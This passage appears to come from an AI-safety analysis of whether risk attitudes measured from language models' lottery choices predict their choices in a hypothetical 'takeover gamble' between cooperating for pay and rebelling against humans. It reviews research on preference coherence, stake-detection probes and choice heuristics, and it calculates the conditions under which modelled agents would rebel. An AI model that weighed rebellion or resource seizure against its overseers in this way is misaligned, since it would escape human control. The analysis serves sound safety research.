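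The fitted logarithmic curve may not reflect how the AI values different quantities. The Thurstonian model infers the distance between two utilities from how reliably the AI picks one outcome over the other. If the AI compares numbers by their ratio, and so finds 1,000 against 2,000 as easy to judge as 10 against 20, the curve will be logarithmic whatever the AI values. Comparing the curve with the AI's choices between lotteries over the same range of quantities would show whether it reflects more than this way of comparing numbers. The study's lottery tests did not trace out such a curve for dollars.

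When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many options, but the fitted utilities still give the wrong answer in a large minority of cases. The questions also asked only about preferences and didn't give the models a task to carry out.

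Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied a stricter test than counting cycles. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, a single ranking with independent noise implies that it picks A over C at least 80% of the time. They had seven open-weight models compare items within four sets of 50, covering city populations, isotope half-lives, jokes, and people a runaway car might hit. All seven violated the condition on all four sets by more than noise could explain, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman before the athlete.

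These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. A model can violate the stricter condition without producing a cycle, and the models in the 2026 study have at most 35 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest in *Utility Engineering*. The violations also appeared for city populations, which have a single correct ranking, so they can't all come from conflicting values. Chawla and colleagues propose that each model contains several internally consistent rankings and uses one or another when it answers. On the car dilemmas, the estimated effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. On the jokes, the estimate for Gemma 4 31B was about three.

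The study involved no money, but the same pattern would also affect the curvature argument. A model might behave like the CARA agent with α = 0.01 in 70% of conversations and like a risk-neutral agent in the rest. If it were offered the small gamble many times, it would take the sure $40 in 70% of cases, and an analyst who assumed one noisy curve would infer moderate caution. But if the prize in the takeover gamble were large enough, the model would rebel in 30% of conversations, and no single curve for the average would show that.

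### Curves fitted to gambles

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, came closer to measuring what the developer needs. They gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters many choices between pairs of money lotteries. A typical question offered either an even chance of $100 or $200, or a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. They then tried many utility functions, including straight lines, CARA, several other concave families and the value function of prospect theory, and checked how well the best one predicted held-out choices.

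| Model | Kind | Choices predicted by the best fit | Best-fitting family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 93.9% | Epstein–Zin |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 82.7% | CRRA |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pre-trained only | 74.9% | CRRA |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | Mathematics | 73.7% | Epstein–Zin |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pre-trained only | 69.6% | Epstein–Zin |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 60.1% | SAHA |

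Guessing would get about half of two-option choices right, so the reasoning model's choices were hardly predictable. Either no curve on the list describes its choices, or it answers too randomly for a curve to help much. Wang and colleagues say the curves fit instruction-tuned models well, but fit pre-trained and "RLHF-aligned" models (those trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback) less well. But the poorly fitting models that had further training were a mathematics model and a reasoning model, so the result is weak evidence about RLHF in general. All six models are also small by current standards.

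Even the good fits are of limited help. Epstein–Zin utility, the best match for the most predictable model, evaluates a gamble as a whole instead of scoring each payoff separately, so Wang and colleagues could not draw it as a curve over money, and the developer would have no curve to extend. Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) was the best fit for the other instruction-tuned model. A CRRA agent makes the same choice when its wealth and every payoff are multiplied by the same factor. Whether its utility has an upper bound depends on one parameter, so knowing that a model fits CRRA does not settle whether it would rebel for a large enough prize. CARA was not the best fit for any of the six models, and many of the fitted curves were not concave.

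The same models also answered a standard questionnaire that financial planners give clients. With neutral instructions, all six scored as average in risk tolerance. A cautious or aggressive tone in the prompt moved both instruction-tuned models to "low" or "high". This behavior may still be coherent, because a model that follows instructions should become more careful when asked to. But to predict a model's attitude to risk in a high-stakes decision, the developer would have to know the tone of its instructions beforehand.

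Wang and colleagues gained firmer control over the models' choices by training them. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, to make the models choose in line with particular utility functions. They then asked the models about risks in five areas of life. Attitudes to financial risk changed most, while attitudes to ethical, social, recreational and health risks changed much less. A utility function over money therefore need not govern a model's choices in all those areas. Seizing resources is an ethical choice as well as a financial one, so a curve fitted to lotteries might apply to only part of that choice.

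### Changing the units or the question

If a model has a utility function over resources, its attitude to a gamble should depend on what the prize is worth, not on how it is labeled. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested models on gambles over different goods and found that, in many cases, they seemed to treat the amount of a good as its utility. It interprets this as strong evidence of risk neutrality where there is no reason to expect the value of an extra unit to rise.

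Another explanation is that the models recognize a textbook problem and multiply each number by its probability. They would then appear to have linear utility for any good in the question, even one that nobody could use a thousand of. A rule for answering lottery questions would explain that pattern better than a utility function over resources. According to the study, answers about lotteries may not predict what models do in agentic and safety-relevant settings.

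*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) separates a model's caution from its preference for a currency label, using two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt first describes people as preferring one currency, for instance 26 Tanas over 28 Tenits. The model then chooses between a lottery, which pays 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, and a safe sum of 10, 8 or 5 in one of the currencies. A very cautious model might take a safe 5 in either. If it takes 5 Tanas but refuses 5 Tenits, caution does not explain the difference, because the risk is the same. The developer could use the same method with dollars, computing credits and an unfamiliar unit of equal value. A model with one utility function over total resources would make the same choices in all three, provided that it understood the exchange rates.

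Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a person's tastes to six models and asked how much she would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for her to be indifferent between it and another. The answers should agree. For example, if she would pay $300 for one flight and $220 for another, and both have the same listed price, the worse one would have to become $80 cheaper. The researchers allowed each item to have any value and still found large mismatches, especially between the two kinds of question. Repeating the questions and averaging the answers did not remove the mismatches.

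The models were judging on someone else's behalf, so the test did not measure their own preferences. It also assumes that each dollar of price matters equally, and a model with a stable but steeply curved utility over money would fail it. But most people's utility is close to a straight line over the price of a hotel room, so curvature is unlikely to explain large gaps. The results of Ford and colleagues suggest that the dollar amounts a model gives depend on the question, which makes it harder to recover a utility curve from those amounts.

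### Preferences that do not motivate

An agent that values an outcome should be willing to work for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether this holds for seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first used the forced-choice method from *Utility Engineering* to measure the models' preferences over outcomes such as saving lives in particular countries or adopting particular policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the models' preferences were highly coherent by that standard.

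Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated from Chinese to English. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the piece won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Judges who could not see the promise compared a version written for a top-third outcome with one written for a bottom-third outcome. Over 8,400 pairs, the version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

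The models could do better work, and the judges could tell when they did. Simply asking the models to try hard produced the better piece in 76.8% of comparisons, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so in 61.2%. Quality fell when the prize was funding for something harmful, and pieces written for that prize won only 40.5% of comparisons with pieces written without a sponsor.

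A defender of utility functions could say that the models did not believe in the sponsor, or that they value doing equally good work for every client. Either would be coherent and would explain why the reward made no difference. But disbelief does not easily explain why the harmful prizes did affect the work. A learned aversion to helping with anything harmful, triggered by the wording, seems a simpler explanation of the whole pattern. Zhou and Ackerman provide good evidence that a model can have orderly preferences in forced choices without those preferences governing its effort elsewhere. The same could well be true of its choices between a sure $40 and a coin flip.

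### Caution from the risk of ruin

Even a model that was consistently cautious about money, in every format and unit, could have a linear utility function. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied idealized agents that maximize total reward but have to stop if their budget reaches zero. Such an agent has a reason to avoid losses that would end its run, because it would miss all later rewards. It also has a reason to take bigger risks, because it can't lose more than it has.

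Their example of recklessness is an assistant that needs to keep its user satisfied and earns 10 points each time it does. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of satisfying the user, and the assistant loses 20 points if it fails. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance, but the assistant loses 100 points if it fails. The moderate answer is better on average, with a gain of 7 points against 4.5. But if the assistant has only 10 points left and one round to go, it can lose at most 10 with either answer. The averages become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so it gives the detailed answer.

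In a variation on the small gamble, the same kind of constraint produces caution. Suppose a risk-neutral agent has no money and must pay a $30 fee after its next choice. If it can't pay, its operators shut it down and it keeps nothing. Staying in operation is worth $1,000 to it. If it takes the sure $40, it has $10 left after the fee plus its future, worth $1,010 together. If it takes the 50% chance of $100, it has a 50% chance of keeping $70 plus its future, and otherwise it gets nothing, so the gamble is worth half of $1,070, or $535. It therefore takes the $40, and it would accept any sure sum of $30 or more over the gamble.

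A developer who didn't know about the fee would conclude that the agent is very risk-averse. If the developer assumed a CARA curve, switching at $30 would imply an α of about 0.018, and by the earlier formula a payment of about $218 should then keep the agent cooperative in the takeover gamble however large the prize. But the developer would have mistaken the agent's loss from being shut down for a ceiling on its utility. If a successful rebellion would also let the agent pay the fee and keep running, it would actually rebel for any prize above about $242.

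With $30 in the bank, the same agent takes the small gamble, because it can pay the fee whether it wins or loses. Jarne Ornia and colleagues did not study language models, but a language model working as an agent may well have a budget, or may have trained on tasks that ended when its money ran out. Before fitting a curve to the model's choices, the developer should therefore give it the same choices again with a comfortable balance and tell it that a loss will not end the task. A model that had learned caution as a habit might ignore this assurance, and its choices would then look just like those of a model with a concave utility function.

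## Rules triggered by signs that the stakes are high

A habit of caution depends on some sign that a lot is at stake, such as a very large number, the word "irreversible" or a request for an administrator's password. If the developer's model relies on such habits, she has to find out which signs trigger them and how the model then behaves. Psychologists and economists have formulated several exact rules of this kind for how people choose between gambles. A language model is unlikely to follow any of them exactly, but we can calculate what each rule implies for the small gamble and the takeover gamble, and the results differ a good deal from what any utility curve would predict.

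### One reason at a time

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed one such rule in *The Priority Heuristic* (2006). It never multiplies a payoff by its probability. Given two options that can only win money, it goes through up to three reasons in a fixed order and stops at the first that is good enough:

1. Compare the smallest amount each option can pay. If the two differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the option with the higher minimum.
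2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of ending up with those minimum amounts. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the option whose minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the option with the larger maximum.

In the small gamble, the minimum amounts are $40 and nothing, and the largest prize is $100. The $40 difference is more than a tenth of $100, so the heuristic selects the sure $40 at the first step without using the probabilities. It would do the same for any sure sum of $10 or more.

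Both options in the takeover gamble can end with nothing, so the first step doesn't settle the choice. Neither does the probability of getting nothing, because 49% for cooperation and 50% for rebellion are too close. The heuristic then compares the maximum payoffs and selects rebellion, because W is larger than $394. It would do so even if W were only $395, when a risk-neutral maximizer would still cooperate because cooperation is worth about $201 on average and rebellion only $197.50. So a system that is more cautious than a risk-neutral agent in the small gamble takes more risk than that agent in the takeover gamble.

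A bigger payment would not help unless it were at least as large as W, but a more reliable one would. If the chance that humans pay rose from 51% to 60%, the probability of getting nothing would be 40% from cooperating and 50% from rebelling, and the heuristic's second step would choose cooperation. The heuristic would then cooperate for a single dollar even if rebellion could win the whole universe, yet at 59% it would rebel. No maximizer with a smooth utility curve behaves like this. For the CARA agent with α = 0.01, moving from 59% to 60% lowers the payment needed for cooperation from about $188 to $179.

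Suppose now that humans could guarantee a payment of $400. The CARA agent would gladly accept. For the heuristic, the guarantee puts $400 between the two minimum amounts, but that has to be compared with a tenth of W. Once W is more than $4,000, the $400 is too small to count, and the heuristic goes on to the probabilities. The sure payment's minimum is $400, which it pays with a probability of 100%, while rebellion's minimum of nothing has a probability of 50%. The heuristic prefers the option whose minimum is less likely, so it turns down the sure $400 and rebels. (Brandstätter and colleagues also round the tenth to a convenient number such as 200 or 500, which would shift the switching point slightly.)

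### The ratio matters and the size does not

If we multiply every payoff by a million, the small gamble becomes a choice between a sure $40 million and a 50% chance of $100 million. The minimum amounts differ by $40 million, which is more than a tenth of the largest prize ($10 million), so the heuristic still takes the sure sum. Dividing the payoffs doesn't change its choice either, so it takes a sure 40 cents over a 50% chance of a dollar, whereas the CARA agent with α = 0.01 gambles because its utility curve is almost straight over such small amounts.

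This could mislead a developer who wants to know whether her model's restraint survives at high stakes. The obvious test is to add zeros to all the sums in the questions on which the model was careful. A model that followed the priority heuristic would pass at every size, even with trillions of dollars at stake. But it would still rebel in the takeover gamble, where the prize for rebelling is far larger than anything humans have offered. She would catch the problem with small sums if she varied the ratio between the prizes, for example by offering a sure $4 against a 50% chance of $100.

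An agent with constant relative risk aversion also ignores the overall scale, so a failure to react to added zeros doesn't show that a model is using a heuristic. The independence condition provides a better test. The heuristic selects the sure $40 in the small gamble but selects a 5% chance of $100 over a 10% chance of $40, which violates the condition. In the second choice, the probabilities of getting nothing are 95% and 90%, a difference too small to count under the heuristic, so it selects the option with the larger prize.

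The heuristic can also produce cyclic preferences. Brandstätter and colleagues apply it to five lotteries that Amos Tversky used in 1969. The first offers a 29% chance of $5.00, and each of the others offers a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize, down to a 46% chance of $4.00. The probabilities of neighbouring lotteries differ by only four or five points, so the heuristic selects the one with the larger prize. But the first and last differ by 17 points, so it selects the last. Most of Tversky's subjects showed the same cycle. They chose the larger prize in 65% to 75% of the comparisons between neighbours, but 63% of choices favoured the last lottery over the first. No utility function can represent this pattern, and the taxi passenger's money pump would work on anyone who kept to it.

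### How well the rule describes people

Brandstätter and colleagues tested the heuristic on 260 problems from four earlier studies, none of them designed with it in mind. The heuristic has no adjustable parameters, yet it predicted the majority's choice in 87% of the problems. Three modified versions of expected utility theory, with parameters fitted to other problems, predicted between 69% and 79%. Cumulative prospect theory, the best known of the three, predicted 77%. In a separate experiment, 121 students took slightly longer to decide when the heuristic required going through three reasons instead of one, as one would expect if they were following its steps.

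Later evidence is less favourable to the heuristic. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013) reviews 28 tests of how people look up information before choosing. Eleven came out in the direction the heuristic predicts, three in the opposite direction, and fourteen showed no significant effect. Cumulative prospect theory also did better than the heuristic at predicting the choices of individuals, as opposed to majorities. These concessions carry some weight because the heuristic's three inventors are among the paper's four authors. In one of the paper's own experiments, people seemed to rely on the heuristic more in difficult problems and to weigh payoffs against probabilities more in easy ones.

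*Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* (Fisher, Larue and Schmidt, 2025) extended the heuristic to a task in which 100 people had to play a gamble once and could then choose to play it again. Participants decided whether to replay before the first round and again after seeing its result, and they often departed from their plans. The extended heuristic could produce such changes, but it predicted too little risk-taking, and a rival model fitted the data much better. Fisher and colleagues also cite earlier findings that rival models do as well as the heuristic, or sometimes better, once researchers estimate their parameters properly.

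The rule's inventors intended it only for choices where neither option is much better on average. In a further set of 450 problems, its advantage disappeared once one option's average payoff was more than about twice the other's. In the quarter of problems where this ratio was highest, averaging 5.8, the rule predicted people's choices barely better than guessing, and multiplying payoffs by probabilities predicted them as well as the best of the more elaborate theories.

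The takeover gamble with an astronomical prize is therefore far outside the range for which anyone has defended the heuristic as a description of people. But this gives us no reason to expect restraint. If people switch to something like average payoffs when the difference is striking, they too would choose W over $394. A chooser that combined both methods would look risk-averse in the small gamble, because the options are close, but would stop being cautious once the prize was large enough to make the difference striking.

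### Attention to what stands out

The priority heuristic considers its reasons in the same order whatever the numbers are. In salience theory, the numbers themselves determine what gets attention. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, suppose that a person overweights the outcomes in which the two options differ most strikingly. If one option pays x and the other pays y in some state of the world, a simple measure of that state's salience is

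σ(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ)

where θ is a positive constant. The numerator makes a state more salient when the payoffs are further apart. The denominator makes the same gap less striking when both payoffs are large, so $100 against nothing stands out more than $1,100 against $1,000.

The person ranks the states by salience and multiplies each state's probability by a number δ, between 0 and 1, once for each step down the ranking. The person then rescales the resulting weights to add up to 1. When δ is 1, the weights equal the true probabilities. As δ gets smaller, the most salient state gets more of the weight. In the simplest version, value is linear in money, so any caution comes entirely from attention.

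In the small gamble, with θ = 1 and δ = 0.6, losing gives the gambler nothing instead of the sure $40, so the salience of that state is 40/41, or 0.98. Winning gives her $100 instead of $40, so its salience is 60/141, or 0.43. Because losing is more salient, its weight rises from 50% to 62.5%, and the weight on winning falls to 37.5%. The gamble is then worth $37.50 to her, so she takes the sure $40.

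In the takeover gamble, the same person's attention pushes her towards risk instead of away from it. Suppose that W is a trillion dollars and that whether humans would pay is independent of whether a rebellion would succeed. The two most salient states are then the ones in which rebellion wins the trillion, and with the same θ and δ, she treats a 50% chance of success as about 73%. Risk neutrality alone would have made her rebel, and the distortion makes rebellion more attractive to her. Someone who fitted a concave utility curve to her choice in the small gamble would wrongly predict that she finds rebellion less attractive than a risk-neutral person would.

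The theory's main support comes from a well-known puzzle. Most people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. If we take a 66% chance of $2,400 away from both options, most people switch to the riskier one. The independence condition implies that removing something common to both options should make no difference. Salience theory explains the switch by a change in what stands out. The possibility of getting nothing stands out against a sure $2,400, and people hardly notice the extra $100. Once both options will probably pay nothing, the $2,500 attracts attention instead. Bordalo and colleagues could make the effect appear or disappear by describing the payoffs differently, and they report that their experiments consistently favoured their weighting over that of prospect theory.

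The theory's proposers ran those experiments themselves, and the theory has more freedom than the priority heuristic, since θ, δ and the form of the salience function can all vary. Ranking the states also produces implausible jumps in the weights. With the values above, and a sure $400 as the alternative, losing is more salient than winning as long as W is below about $321,000. Just above that, the order flips and the weight on winning jumps from 37.5% to 62.5%, although the prize has hardly changed. A smoother version of the theory would avoid this. The exact weights are less useful to the developer than the general lesson that a fixed mechanism of attention can produce caution in one choice and recklessness in another, without any change in how much the chooser values money.

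*Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* describes a more extreme rule, which picks the option that is better on the attribute where the two differ most and ignores everything else. In the takeover gamble, the probabilities differ by one percentage point and the prizes by a factor of billions, so the rule would pick the option with the larger prize. As the title indicates, the choices such a rule makes often look like those of an agent that computes utilities, which is one more reason not to infer a utility function from consistent choices.

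### Real and hypothetical money

All these rules depend only on the numbers in the question, so they give the same answer whether $100 is actually offered or only described. People distinguish the two, and the best-known evidence comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). Holt and Laury gave 212 people, mostly students, a list of ten choices between a safe option that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who went by average payoffs would take the safe option four times and then switch, so each additional safe choice indicates more caution.

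The participants then faced the same list with every payment multiplied by 20, 50 or 90. Many saw it twice, once as a hypothetical question and once for cash. In the largest version, the risky option paid either $346.50 or $9.

| Payments multiplied by | Average safe choices, hypothetical | Average safe choices, real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5.2 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

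People became much more careful as the sums grew when the money was real, but not when it was hypothetical. At 90 times the original payments, six of the 18 participants refused to take any risk of ending up with the $9. Of the 93 people who answered both the real and hypothetical versions at 20 times the original payments, 44 were more cautious with real money and seven were less so. Holt and Laury concluded that people who answer hypothetical questions cannot imagine how they would behave with real money, and usually underestimate how much they will avoid risk.

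Several of the accounts discussed so far fit these results poorly. The priority heuristic predicts nine safe choices on this list, whatever the multiplier. The safe option's minimum is $1.50 higher, far more than a tenth of $3.85, so the heuristic picks the risky option only in the last choice, where that option pays $3.85 for certain. But at the original payments, more than four-fifths of the participants made six safe choices or fewer. Constant relative risk aversion also predicts the same number of safe choices at every scale. CARA predicts more caution as payments rise, but it greatly overestimates the increase. A coefficient that gives about the right number of safe choices at the original payments predicts nine at 20 times those payments, where people made six. Holt and Laury had to combine constant relative risk aversion and CARA in one formula to fit the data.

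The participants always saw the small payments before the large ones, so practice or contrast might have produced part of the effect. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave some people the list with tenfold payments straight away and others the original list first. Measured relative risk aversion was 0.37 at the original payments. At the tenfold payments, it was 0.74 for people who had already seen the small ones and 0.57 for those who had not. A little over half of the apparent effect was therefore due to the size of the payments, and the rest to the order. Harrison and colleagues still accept that larger stakes make people more cautious.

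In a reply with the same main title, published the same year, Holt and Laury repeated the experiment with each person seeing only one list. Multiplying payments by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 for real money and from 5.6 to 5.7 for hypothetical money, though the second increase was not statistically significant. So the contrast between real and hypothetical stakes does not depend on the order. The exact level of caution is less certain because it also depends on the list. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, in *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, found that people appear systematically less risk-averse when the experimenter removes some of the items.

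The developer's high-stakes tests are all hypothetical, as were the lotteries that Wang and colleagues and others gave to language models. In people, hypothetical tests would have missed the whole effect of the stakes. People were more careful when the money was real, which is reassuring, but there is no reason to count on the same being true of a model. A model also has to infer from the prompt whether the stakes are real, whereas a person in a laboratory knows whether the experimenter will pay. How real the situation looks is therefore one more cue for a heuristic policy. A model might have learned to answer exam-like questions one way and handle a live terminal another way, and graders who reward prudent answers would shape the first behavior more than the second.

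### Do language models register the stakes?

A model can respond to high stakes as such only if something in its processing distinguishes them from low stakes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that at least one model does so. A probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a text has some property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing the text. The probes in this paper estimated whether the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, as when someone asks a chatbot for medical advice.

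The researchers had GPT-4o write varied examples of high-stakes and low-stakes messages. In one high-stakes message, the writer complains that negligence on a construction site is endangering everyone, while the writer of a low-stakes one rages at length about friends who cannot agree on where to have dinner. The first batch relied too much on particular words, so the researchers generated situations and messages in separate steps and removed examples in which a single word such as "trivial" gave away the stakes. They then trained probes on the activations of one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on quite different material, including medical notes, mental health conversations, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

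On the datasets used for development, the best probe design scored a randomly chosen high-stakes text above a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 95% of the time on average. On the test datasets, probes did about as well as separate medium-sized language models judging the same texts, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Probes did much worse when false alarms had to be rare. When the threshold was set to flag only 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%.

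So a very simple classifier can detect information about stakes inside the model. This information seems to be spread across the conversation, because the probes that combined all the words did best and a probe that used only the last word did badly. But these stakes are possible harms, mostly to users and other people, whereas the stakes in the takeover gamble are what the model itself could gain or lose. McKenzie and colleagues did not test whether the model represents stakes of this second kind, and a probe trained on their examples might give a low score to a lottery question with a trillion-dollar prize.

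### From noticing to acting

Even a perfect probe would show only that a model has the information, not that the model uses it in its decisions. Similarly, Holt and Laury's participants could see that a hypothetical $346.50 was more than $3.85, but they chose as before. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the sponsors' promises made no measurable difference to the models' work unless the prize was something harmful, so signs of harm may affect what models do in a way that promised gains do not.

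Testing whether a representation of stakes influences a model's choices requires changing that representation. Researchers can do this by shifting the model's activations in the direction a probe has identified, while keeping the prompt the same. If the model then accepted smaller sure sums in place of the 50% chance of $100 than it did before, the representation would be affecting its caution. If its choices stayed the same, the model might represent the stakes without using them here, or the probe might have found something correlated with them.

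A simpler experiment, which needs no intervention, is to present the takeover gamble in the two forms described earlier: as an explicit offer of a trillion dollars, and as a series of administrative steps with no sum attached. The developer could record a suitable probe's score and the model's behavior in each case. Suppose the model refuses the offer but carries out the steps. If the score is high only for the offer, the model has probably failed to recognize what the steps would lead to, and training on more examples of disguised high-stakes situations might help. If the score is high in both cases, the model has registered the stakes, so its caution must depend on something else, such as the mention of money, and more training in recognition would not help.

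### One cue, opposite responses

If a model notices high stakes and this affects its choices, it could become either more or less cautious. The direction depends on what training rewarded when large numbers or other signs of high stakes were present.

Three models could have the same record on everyday sums but respond differently to astronomical ones, depending on their training. Suppose the first learned to process payments, and its graders rewarded it for pausing and asking a human whenever a transfer was unusually large. It now hesitates over very large sums. The second learned to negotiate and trade, and its graders rewarded large profits, so it becomes more eager as the sums grow. The third met astronomical sums mostly in philosophy problems and probability exercises, where graders rewarded it for multiplying the numbers and reporting the larger product. It would treat a sum in the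 trillions as an exercise, and might not apply its usual caution with money.

A toy calculation makes the point more exactly. Let n be the number of zeros in the prize, so that n is 2 for $100 and 12 for $1 trillion. Suppose each zero adds an amount a to the model's attraction to the risky option and an amount b to its alarm, and that it has a constant reluctance c to take risks. It takes the risky option if

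(a − b)n − c > 0

Let the first model have a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and c = 1, and the second a = 0.1, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2. At $100, both score −0.6, so they decline equally firmly. At $1 trillion, the first scores +1.4 and takes the risk, while the second scores −2.6 and refuses more firmly. The test at $100 mostly measured the first model's general reluctance (c), which has little effect when the prize is enormous. The choice then depends mainly on whether attraction or alarm grows faster with the stakes.

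In this example, the developer could tell the two models apart without testing prizes near a trillion dollars, because the first already takes the risk at $1 million. Measuring how a model's caution changes as the prize grows is therefore more informative than measuring its caution at one prize size. However, real responses may not grow so regularly, and which numbers a model treats as large may depend on the numbers it saw in training.

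Current safety training probably pushes models towards alarm in many settings. Ouyang and colleagues found that it makes models more cautious in economic choices, and developers have obvious reasons to reward care where a mistake could hurt someone. This is mildly encouraging for takeover opportunities that look dangerous. But the alarm is tied to whatever the training examples had in common, which may be visible signs of danger such as weapons, threats or suspiciously generous offers, and the administrative form of the takeover gamble has none of these.

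Attraction and alarm can also combine in a way that no single trend would reveal. A model might grow more careful as sums rise from $100 to $1 million, because transfers of that size trigger its habit of asking for approval. It might then gamble freely with $1 trillion, because no real transfer is that large and the question resembles a puzzle. The developer would see caution increase over the whole range of realistic payments, as she would hope to see in a maximizer with a CARA curve.

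## How the range of stakes seen in training shapes choices beyond it

If a model grows more careful as stakes rise to $1 million but gambles with $1 trillion, the larger sum is unlike anything it saw in training. Its choice then depends on how its learned habits extend to unfamiliar cases. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people, whose sense of whether a sum is large seems to depend on the sums they are used to. If language models are similar, a model's apparent utility curve may partly reflect the amounts in its training data, and we shouldn't expect the curve to continue smoothly past the largest of them.

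### An amount is worth its rank

Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, propose that people have no stable internal scale for the value of money. To judge a sum, a person recalls some other sums and counts how many of them it beats. The proposal draws on evidence that people can easily tell which of two things is bigger or brighter but are bad at estimating the size or brightness of either. If a sum has rank R, counting from the bottom, in a sample of N amounts that includes it, its value is

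r = (R − 1)/(N − 1)

which is the share of the other amounts that are smaller. So $10 is worth 3/4 to someone who has $2, $5, $8 and $15 in mind, but 1/4 to someone who is thinking of $2, $15, $19 and $25.

Comparing sums with those seen before can produce a concave utility curve without any diminishing taste for money. Stewart and colleagues looked at a year of payments into accounts at a leading British bank and found many small payments and few large ones. A rise from £100 to £200 therefore moves past many more payments than a rise from £900 to £1,000. Anyone who compared sums with payments like these would look risk-averse because small payments are more common than large ones.

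### A ceiling at the largest remembered prize

Stewart and colleagues were writing about people, and the following calculation is an illustration, not one of their results. Suppose an agent values each amount by its rank among the prizes it met in training, gives nothing a value of 0, and multiplies each value by its probability. Its remembered prizes run from $1 to $100 and are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, so there are as many between $1 and $10 as between $10 and $100. (The bank payments were fairly close to this pattern.)

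In the small gamble, $40 has a rank of about 0.80. The $100 prize has a rank of 1, and a 50% chance of it is worth 0.50, so the agent takes the sure $40. In the takeover gamble, $394 and W are both larger than every remembered prize, so each has a rank of 1. Cooperation is worth 0.51 and rebellion 0.50, so the agent cooperates however large W is.

If the remembered prizes instead range from $1 to $1 trillion, the sure $40 is worth 0.13 and the 50% chance of $100 is worth 0.08, so the agent still takes the $40. But $394 now has a rank of 0.22, while a prize of $1 trillion or more has a rank of 1. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.11 and rebellion 0.50, so the agent rebels.

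The last column of the table gives the smallest payment that would keep the agent cooperative no matter how large the prize for rebelling, if the agent had a 51% chance of receiving the payment.

| Largest remembered prize | Value of a sure $40 | Value of a 50% chance of $100 | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.80 | 0.50 | $91 |
| $1,000 | 0.53 | 0.33 | $873 |
| $1 million | 0.27 | 0.17 | $763,000 |
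| $1 trillion | 0.13 | 0.08 | $582 billion |

All four agents would swap the small gamble for any sure sum above $10, so the developer could not tell them apart by varying the sure sum. Each behaves like an agent with a logarithmic utility function up to its largest remembered prize, which acts as a ceiling above which its scores stop rising. An agent whose remembered prizes stopped at $10 million would therefore make the same choices as the agent described at the start, whose scores are capped at that sum. Tests using only prizes below the ceiling could not locate it, but someone with access to the training data might.

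Including even a few astronomical prizes in training, perhaps to prepare the model for them, would make an agent of this kind more willing to rebel. Suppose the agent remembers 100 prizes, 99 of them below $394 and one of $1 trillion. The $394 payment then has a rank of 0.99, cooperation is worth 0.505, and the agent still cooperates. With two trillion-dollar prizes among the 100, the value of cooperation falls to 0.4998 and the agent rebels for a prize larger than $1 trillion. Examples that also rewarded the cautious choice might teach a separate habit of caution, but familiarity with huge sums alone would not help.

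Stewart and colleagues also assume that the sample contains the other amounts on offer. This weakens the case for cooperation, because $394 is always smaller than W. If the agent recalls only five prizes, all of them small, $394 is larger than five of the six amounts it is compared with. Cooperation is then worth 0.425, and the agent rebels. It would cooperate only if the chance of payment were above 60%. For a 51% chance to be enough, it would need to recall more than 50 small prizes. People can hold only a few items in mind, which is why the 2006 paper considers samples as small as five. A language model can draw on far more than five amounts from its training, although nobody has established that it compares amounts in this way.

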